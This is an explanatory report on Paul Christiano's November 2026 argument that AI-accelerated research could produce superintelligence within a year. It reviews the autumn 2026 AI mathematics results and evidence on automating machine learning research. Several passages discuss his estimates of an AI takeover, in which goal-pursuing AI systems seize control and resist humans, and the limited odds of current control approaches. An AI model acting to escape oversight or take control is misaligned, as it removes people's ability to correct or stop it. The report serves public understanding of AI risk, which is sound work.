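# Paul Christiano's November 2026 case that AI-driven research could bring superintelligence within months

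## What did Christiano argue in November 2026?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto and a long podcast interview, in which he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought this could soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. He put the chance of that happening within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down.

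### Christiano's background

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it toward the kind they rate highly. The technique made modern chatbots possible. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he leads work on understanding neural networks from their internal computations. He has also worked for the US government under two administrations, first as technical director of the US AI Safety Institute and now as a senior technical adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

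In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government post, he takes no part in anything involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano told the podcast's listeners he spoke as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views. Readers could easily assume that OpenAI shares the forecast, because headlines in November mostly called him an "OpenAI board member". Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, raises the worry that some researchers who issue such warnings work for nonprofits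 that need donations, and that urgency raises money. That is a reason to check the evidence, most of which other people produced, instead of accepting it because of Christiano's standing.

### The basic concepts

Developers train an AI model by having computers run through an enormous body of text and tasks and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes. Developers can get a more capable model by using more training compute, which means more chips or longer runs. They can also find better methods that get more capability from the same chips, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new method reaches in one month a level that used to take the same chips two months, it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

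Better methods come from research, which needs both researchers and computers, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. The computation used for these tests is called experiment compute. An AI system can take over a researcher's thinking and coding, but the tests still need chips to run on.

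Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train more capable successors. The term covers a company where AI agents do the staff's former work on the next model, as well as a single machine that rewrites its own code. In an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate, because each generation of models does better research than the last and so produces the next one sooner. AI could take over all the research without causing an explosion. If good ideas became harder to find as quickly as the AI researchers improved, progress would continue at a steady rate.

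Christiano set a high standard for superintelligence, describing systems that humans would have "very little chance of competing with" or controlling. A system that could do all of AI research might still be poor at running a factory or winning an election, so his argument has to show how AI that is good at improving AI would lead to AI that is good at nearly everything.

### The lectures and the interviews

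Christiano made his case in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, part of an annual series on AI safety that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, hosts in Toronto. The organiser's programme (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*) lists three evenings: what is and is not working in alignment on Monday 9 November, staying in control of self-improving AI on Tuesday 10 November, and governance on Wednesday 11 November. He discussed the pace of progress mainly on the Tuesday, but he opened the series with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation of "takeover": AI systems that pursue goals would call the shots on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

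The Canadian technology news site BetaKit covered the Tuesday lecture the next day in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The headline is based on a remark Christiano made to the audience. He said that the current pace cannot go on indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" that a slowdown will come in the next four years. He thought it reasonably likely that another ten years of progress would come before a slowdown. BetaKit's interview with him, which it shared with other media, took place a month before the lecture and appeared on 8 October as *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).

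The remark about slowing is a more modest claim than the superintelligence forecast. Someone could agree that nothing will slow AI before 2030 and still expect it to improve only at today's rate. Christiano's one-year forecast depends on progress getting faster, which he argued for separately in the same lecture, saying that recursive self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration".

Christiano gave his probabilities most clearly in *Paul Christiano* (2026), a 99-minute interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November. The best text on the mechanism is Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), which he published on 9 September.

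### The argument in six steps

Christiano made the case in pieces on these different occasions. In order, it runs like this:

1. AI progress sped up over the past year. Christiano told the Tuesday audience so. The evening before, he had called the field's trajectory over the last three to six months "extremely alarming" to people who follow it closely.

2. Mathematics shows how abrupt a surge can be. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano argued that the advances of October surpassed those of the previous decade, and said that many people took them as an alarming "warning shot".

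3. Machine learning research resembles mathematics. Christiano asked what would follow if the same thing happened there. He granted that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and that a shortage of compute holds it back more. On the other side, it attracts far more attention and investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have the automation of AI research as a major goal.

4. AI is already speeding up its own development. On the podcast, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes, he said that AI development is increasingly automated and that this rapidly raises both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into it. For outside evidence he pointed to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which an independent evaluator estimated that Anthropic's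 models were improving about twice as fast as before.

5. The speed-up feeds on itself. Once AI can do all of AI research, every improvement in training and algorithms directly yields more and better AI researchers, who go on to find further improvements. Diminishing returns work against this loop, and so do limits on compute. Christiano wrote that the loop "might be strong enough" to overcome both, and called the existing evidence very uncertain.

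6. Superintelligence may come soon. Within six months of full automation, he wrote, the field could see more algorithmic progress than in all the years since the Transformer, the neural network design on which today's language models run. The Transformer is nearly a decade old. He believes that progress on this scale would result in superintelligent systems.

People can observe and measure a good part of this, including the past year's speed-up, the results in mathematics, and the growing use of AI inside the laboratories. They may still disagree about how large each effect is. The likeness between mathematics and machine learning is an analogy, which Christiano posed to his audience as a question. AI research is not yet fully automated, so the feedback loop remains a prediction. The evidence is therefore weaker for the steps closer to superintelligence, which may be why his estimate is no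 higher than one in three.

The steps also depend on each other less than their numbering suggests. The analogy with mathematics and METR's estimate both support the idea that AI can do much of an AI researcher's job, and either could be wrong without undermining the other. Neither is much evidence that a speed-up would keep compounding. A company could double its pace once, because good coding agents had arrived, and then stay at that pace for years. The claim that superintelligence could arrive within months depends on the loop in step 5, where Christiano's wording is most guarded.

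### What "months" means here

Christiano counts his months from two different starting points, and it is easy to run them together.

The six months in the September statement refer to how long an intelligence explosion might take once AI can do all of AI research. They don't include the time it takes AI to reach that point. For that, Christiano cited a prediction by OpenAI that AI might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. He called his own forecast extremely uncertain and gave a range from several months to several years.

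Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a similar scenario from the Toronto lectures, in which AI goes from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" in just a few months. Christiano used it to ask whether governments and companies could slow down in time. This scenario, too, specifies how long the change would take but not when it would begin.

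He came closer to naming a date on the podcast, where he said it was urgent to understand whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months away". Patel's title for the episode includes the line "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Christiano was describing possibilities he finds plausible enough to investigate immediately. He did not say that three months was likely, and the only probability he gave for superintelligence was the one for a full year.

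Some rough arithmetic shows how demanding that one-year figure is. If an explosion takes about six months from full automation, then superintelligence by November 2027 needs full automation by about May 2027. To give this a chance of one in three, Christiano has to put a lot of weight on the short end of his own September range, and on a date well inside OpenAI's 18 months. (The explosion might be shorter, or get going before automation is complete, and either would relax the deadline somewhat.)

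### The probabilities and their conditions

Christiano told Patel that his one-in-three estimate applies "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow". He also thinks it pretty likely that developers will need to slow down in some way, and he called on them to stop improving their training algorithms for now. His overall estimate of the chance of superintelligence within the year, allowing for a possible slowdown, is therefore presumably lower, but he gave no number for it.

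Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it at "significantly more than" 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them. His estimate for takeover is lower than his estimate for superintelligence because people might keep control of a superintelligent system. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach to control better than even odds of working. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence combined with even odds of losing control would give about a 17% chance of takeover, which is consistent with the higher estimate. This is only a consistency check, since several approaches together might work better than any one alone.

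The takeover estimate is less precise than the headlines about "10%" imply. In September, Christiano put the probability of a loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and warned that these numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model. His estimate may have more than doubled over the next ten weeks, since Constantin lists the mathematics results and METR's finding under what changed his view. But 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so someone who still believed 4% could have used the same phrase.

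In the Monday lecture, he said that if the world builds AI as quickly as it can, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip", and that even with realistic policy responses the risk "remains exceptionally high". The coin-flip estimate depends on a similar condition to the one-in-three estimate. Dellinger reports that Christiano did not expect companies like OpenAI to build as fast as they can.

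Accounts differ on how soon Christiano thought the nearer danger could come. Wells quotes him from the Monday lecture on "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gives the same window. BetaKit, writing about the Tuesday, quotes "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Both may be accurate, since Christiano had said six to 18 months in the October interview and went back to six to 12 on the podcast. In October, though, he was describing a real chance that AI systems would by then be powerful enough to defeat humanity if they tried, which is slightly different from the risk of a takeover because a takeover also requires that they try.

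Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, wrongly attributes to Christiano an estimate by Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris gave a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from going about life normally. Dellinger had quoted Shlegeris and Christiano in the same article.

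## What did AI achieve in mathematics in the autumn of 2026?

By the time Christiano gave his lecture on 10 November, AI models had exhausted the hardest standard test of their mathematical ability. OpenAI had published work on 372 open problems in one day, and a startup had just proved a central conjecture about quantum computers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result of the autumn, can't have been among Christiano's reasons, because it came ten days after the lecture and four days after Patel published his interview.

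### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to measure AI models. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest part, when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a later score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released a new model in September 2026, and the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98%. OpenAI called the tier saturated, because a test can't measure much further progress once a model gets almost everything right.

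GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the Tier 4 problems of FrontierMath don't suggest that it had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant.

AI systems began to solve important open problems only in 2026. Unlike FrontierMath problems, whose authors already know the answers, open problems have no known solution. On 20 May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August the company presented *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By early September Anthropic and Google had also reported advances,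 according to Axios's *AI is changing math* (2026).

In September OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's model proved that a solution can break down in finite time even when the force on the fluid is smooth. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent a year on the same problem with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A post in *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, relays Buckmaster's concern that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which would have given the model a head start from human work.

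### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. An unreleased model had produced the papers after attempting about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection in the first few days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42% of the problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The company had warned that results without a computer-checked version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns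 of Errors*.

Several of the problems were famous ones:

- **The Riemann zeta function.** The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all sit on its centre line. Until October mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. In 199 pages, the model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side.
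- **Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do so for whole numbers.
- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** The model proved this conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is out of practical reach.

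A computer can sometimes disprove a conjecture by searching until it finds a counterexample. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so this kind of search cannot explain most of the release.

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computation cost $100 to $1,000. The zeta function result did not follow the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

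These averages leave out failed attempts. The model succeeded, fully or partly, on about 9% of the problems it attempted, well below the 45% OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model used about 32 hours of computation for each published result. That is still very little for a problem that specialists have spent years on. Outsiders can't examine the process closely, since OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

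### How an AI system finds and checks a proof

Systems differ in detail, but the process generally has four stages.

1. The model proposes arguments. Someone gives it the statement of a problem, and it writes out possible lines of attack in ordinary mathematical language. It may also run code, for instance to test a guess on small cases.

2. The system makes many attempts in parallel. Copies of the model can pursue different ideas or work on separate parts of the problem. Most attempts fail, but only one has to succeed.

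3. The system checks the attempts. Another model can grade a written proof and look for gaps. In the pipeline that *10 Problems* describes, the grader belongs to a different family of models from the solver, because a model tends to overlook its own kind of mistake. For a stricter check, the system translates the proof into Lean.

4. The system learns from the outcome. Within a run, a failed check identifies the step that doesn't work, and the model repairs it or splits it into smaller problems. Developers can also use the outcomes in training, by rewarding the model for proofs that pass so that it reasons more often in the ways that led to them. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can judge success without waiting for a person.

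Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof sets out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. The program checks that each step follows logically from what came before, and rejects any proof with a gap, even if the missing step sounds plausible. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. This can be easy, as with October's zeta function result. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. Checking the statement of a problem with more elaborate definitions takes an expert.

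### One proof in detail: the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November, four days before Christiano's lecture. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in the late 2000s to find out when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum speedups exploit a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could achieve such speedups on random inputs, which almost never have a pattern.

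They measured speed by how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a quantum computer takes T looks and then answers yes or no. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2T and with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is about the influence of single bits on such polynomials, where influence means the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with four bits:

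f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every polynomial of degree d whose value varies appreciably has a bit with an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, no matter how many bits there are.

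If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and filling in its value, until no remaining bit has much influence. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. The number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

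PSI's research system ran many instances of an Anthropic model that is not public. It had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and during that work it improved the result twice.

People chose the problem and built the system, and David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort. The proof also builds on earlier human work, including ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. That August, four researchers had proved a special case of what the conjecture predicts about quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model inside it. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

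People also reviewed the proof, in addition to the Lean check. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Halverson checked the argument and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. The four researchers behind the August result read the full proof, sent comments, and wrote a shorter exposition for experts.

The conjecture was not in OpenAI's October release, which surprised Aaronson because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. PSI had told him about its proof several weeks before the announcement. So at about the time of OpenAI's release, another company had solved a prominent problem missing from it, using a model from a developer other than OpenAI. This is some evidence that the surge did not depend on one firm's methods.

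### Results after the lecture

Developments in the two weeks after 10 November made it harder to believe the sceptical argument that new models had cleared the easier part of a long backlog of problems and would soon get stuck.

- **20 November: the Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. On the same day as the Riemann proof,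 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

- **23 November: VP ≠ VNP.** This is an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and researchers have long regarded it as a warm-up for it. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that looks much like the determinant of a matrix but seems far harder to compute. Anthropic proved that no formula-like circuit of reasonable size can compute it in general, and OpenAI published its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two. For an n×n matrix, Anthropic's minimum circuit size grows like exp(log^(4/3) n) and OpenAI's like exp(log^(5/4) n). Both are faster than any power of n but slower than exponential.

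- **24 November: matrix multiplication.** In October OpenAI had found a way to multiply n×n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. It now proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Alpöge guided Claude's search for the Riemann proof, whereas most of October's results needed only a prompt. The results from a single prompt matter more to Christiano's argument, which is about AI that can do research with little human help.

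### Did October surpass the previous decade?

BetaKit reports this claim in paraphrase, so it isn't clear what Christiano was counting. Whether it holds depends a great deal on that.

If he meant the number of results, the claim is false. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so OpenAI's 722 are a small addition. But most of the mathematicians' papers don't solve a well-known problem, and few people would measure a decade of mathematics by counting results.

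The fame of the problems is a better measure, but it is hard to apply. Leech and colleagues found that the October results included apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems on one list, which AI models had ranked. Because the list covers only problems that were still open, it leaves out those that people solved in the previous ten years. It therefore shows how much of the backlog was apparently solved in October, but not how that compares with the previous decade.

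The Millennium Prize Problems are a fixed list of seven that the Clay Institute chose in 2000. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s. AI systems then helped to solve two more within about three months, one in September and the other in November. By this measure, mathematics made much more progress in the autumn of 2026 than in the previous decade, but October alone doesn't surpass that decade because neither solution came that month.

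Experts can also judge how important the results are. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, which Epoch sorted by significance using mathematicians' opinions. For the October release, the most useful judgement is in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He picked out about a dozen results, mostly in theoretical computer science, and wrote that any one of them could have been "result of the year" in some area. He thought that a few, such as the Unique Games proof, could have been result of the year for all of theoretical computer science. If he is right, it is fair, or at least not wildly wrong, to say that his field got a decade's worth of top results in one day.

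Christiano's claim is harder to support for mathematics as a whole. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as "Fields Medal level", after the prize that goes to at most four mathematicians every four years. A decade produces about ten medallists, so three such results would be closer to three or four years' worth than ten. The comparison is crude, since the medal usually rewards a body of work and three is a minimum, but it suggests that the claim is an exaggeration for some fields, even if it is about right for others.

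Mathematics gives Christiano an example of AI going very quickly from minor contributions to major ones. His argument needs nothing more from it, so he can do without the comparison with a decade. OpenAI announced one important result in May, ten in August and 372 in October. These counts make the change look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI decides when to publish and how many problems to attempt, and some of the October papers carry September dates. The difficulty of the problems is better evidence, because a company can't solve the Unique Games Conjecture just by trying more problems. In July 2025 the best models failed on about 95% of Tier 4's problems, whose answers people already knew, and sixteen months later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

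### Solved problems and understanding

The mathematician Collas (2026) objects to judging mathematics by its accumulated results. In his view, its real product is shared human understanding, gained through effort, and results are only a by-product. AI is making results much easier to produce, but people still have to work through them one at a time to turn them back into shared understanding. Collas thinks machines cannot contribute to that process.

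People do not yet understand many of the autumn's results. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, but she found the paper on it so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). People can rewrite AI proofs to make them clearer. Within days of PSI's announcement, Aaronson pointed his readers to a "beautiful-looking exposition" of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

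Measured by human understanding, October's advances in mathematics did not come close to surpassing a decade's, and people may need years to absorb what the models found. But Christiano uses the surge as evidence of what AI can do, and that evidence depends little on whether anyone understands the proofs. A better method for training AI models would work even if no one could explain why. In October Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to review other AI. Proofs that specialists can't read without a model's help are an early example of this.

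The distinction between results and understanding matters more when judging what kind of research the models have mastered. Mathematicians had already posed all of these problems, most of them in precise terms, and had often developed much of the relevant theory. The surge is strong evidence that AI can answer hard questions of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can decide which questions are worth asking.

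## Is machine learning research going the way of mathematics?

Machine learning research sped up in 2026, but it has not surged as mathematics did in October. AI models already outdo people at some research tasks that a computer can score, but they are much weaker at deciding what is worth investigating. Even good ideas for training large models need tests that take a lot of time and computing power.

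BetaKit reported that Christiano asked whether machine learning could see a similar surge despite being "messier" and more limited by compute. He also pointed out that it receives more investment, which matters because companies choose which skills to train into their models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin notes that companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because it would help them automate their own research. But heavy investment may leave less for AI to find. Companies already pay large teams to look for better training methods, whereas only a handful of specialists had worked on some of October's mathematical problems.

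### How the two fields compare

Wiblin says METR and many others have observed that models improve fastest where they get frequent signals of whether an attempt is succeeding. In mathematics, proof checkers like Lean provide these signals. Machine learning researchers can get a similar signal by training a small model with a new method and automatically measuring how well it predicts text that wasn't in its training data. This measurement is less clear-cut than a proof, though. Two runs of the same method end slightly differently because they start from different random numbers, so a researcher has to repeat a test before trusting a small gain. A model that predicts text better may also be no better at other tasks, such as keeping to a long plan.

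Machine learning research and mathematics differ more in cost. A small machine learning experiment can be as cheap as one of October's typical proofs, but a full training run occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months.

Small experiments are not enough because their results don't always hold for large models, whereas a theorem about all whole numbers holds for large ones too. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable. Researchers therefore test a promising method again at several sizes, and each test costs more than the last.

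Choosing good questions matters in both fields, but mathematicians had already posed the problems that AI solved in October. In machine learning, the overall goal is clear enough (a more capable model for the same compute), and the hard part is choosing which experiments to run on scarce chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an argument that this choice matters less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, and fix it. That is plausible, and it means AI could speed up research a good deal without having brilliant ideas. But scaling things up is also the part of the work that uses the most chips.

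Small improvements are useful in machine learning, whereas a mathematical proof with a gap in it may be worth very little. A training method that gives 3% more capability per chip is worth having, and twenty such methods, if they work together, are equivalent to about 80% more compute. AI could therefore speed up machine learning through many small improvements, without any result as striking as the Unique Games proof.

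### One idea, from proposal to adoption

The history of Muon, an optimiser from 2024, illustrates which parts of machine learning research AI could take over. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its internal numbers during training. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each number separately. Muon treats the numbers in a layer as a single matrix and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest.

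The researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight chips. Muon cut the record from about 31 minutes to 25. A run of that length uses a little over three chip-hours, which rent for roughly ten dollars, so contestants can afford to try many ideas. AI can do nearly everything at this stage, from proposing a change to writing the code, running it and reading the result, and many copies can do this at once.

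METR has studied how much AI agents contributed to the speedrun, but the results are hard to interpret. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, 4o4-ai's summary of the study, gives several reasons. An agent may have seen the winning idea in its training data, the public record contains only successful attempts, and training a model this small may differ substantially from training a frontier model.

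The Chinese company Moonshot AI had to make two changes to Muon before it suited larger models, one of which stopped the model's internal numbers from growing too large. In February 2025 the company reported that the modified Muon needed only about half as much training compute as AdamW. Establishing this took a series of training runs at increasing sizes. AI could now write most of the code for such a series and diagnose what went wrong, but neither humans nor AI can fix a problem until a run has gone far enough to reveal it.

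Moonshot then scaled Muon up further for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. As it did so, certain values inside the network began to grow out of control, and the company had to add a correction. Moonshot released the model in July 2025, nine months after the speedrun record.

An AI system that thought and coded instantly would have shortened those nine months, but would still have had to wait for the runs to finish. AI might also save some of the compute by picking better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early, though how much would depend on its judgement.

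### Research tasks that a computer can score

The benchmarks in *When AI builds itself*, whose figures run to the second quarter of 2026, cover the stages of research that AI could most easily take over. One is SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix a reported bug in a real codebase and pass the project's tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Another, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark 15 months later.

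Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is direct evidence that AI can outdo people at a piece of machine learning engineering. But the factor of 52 won't carry over to a company's main training code, because engineers have already spent years making that code fast.

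In a more ambitious experiment, published in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a difficulty with scale that Muon also had.

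Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the human chose the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the human in 51% of cases in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did better in 64% in April 2026. Because the sample is small, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also favours the models, because the human had chosen badly in every case. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

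### METR's capability update

METR measures models by their time horizon. It hires experts to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the experts needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than the experts.

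By early 2026 this measure was becoming unreliable. Most of the tasks behind METR's original trend had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test can't distinguish between models that pass nearly all of it. Adding harder tasks is expensive because METR has to pay an expert for days or weeks to find out how long each one takes. For many of the longest tasks, it relied on estimates instead.

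On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on abilities that matter to AI research. The new test set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

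With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If that continued, models in November 2027 would manage tasks that take a person about ten work weeks. Growth isn't accelerating much, though, since METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was already about four months. Christiano's argument depends on progress speeding up, so the time horizons support it only weakly.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed these numbers to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than the claim that models can do a week's work.

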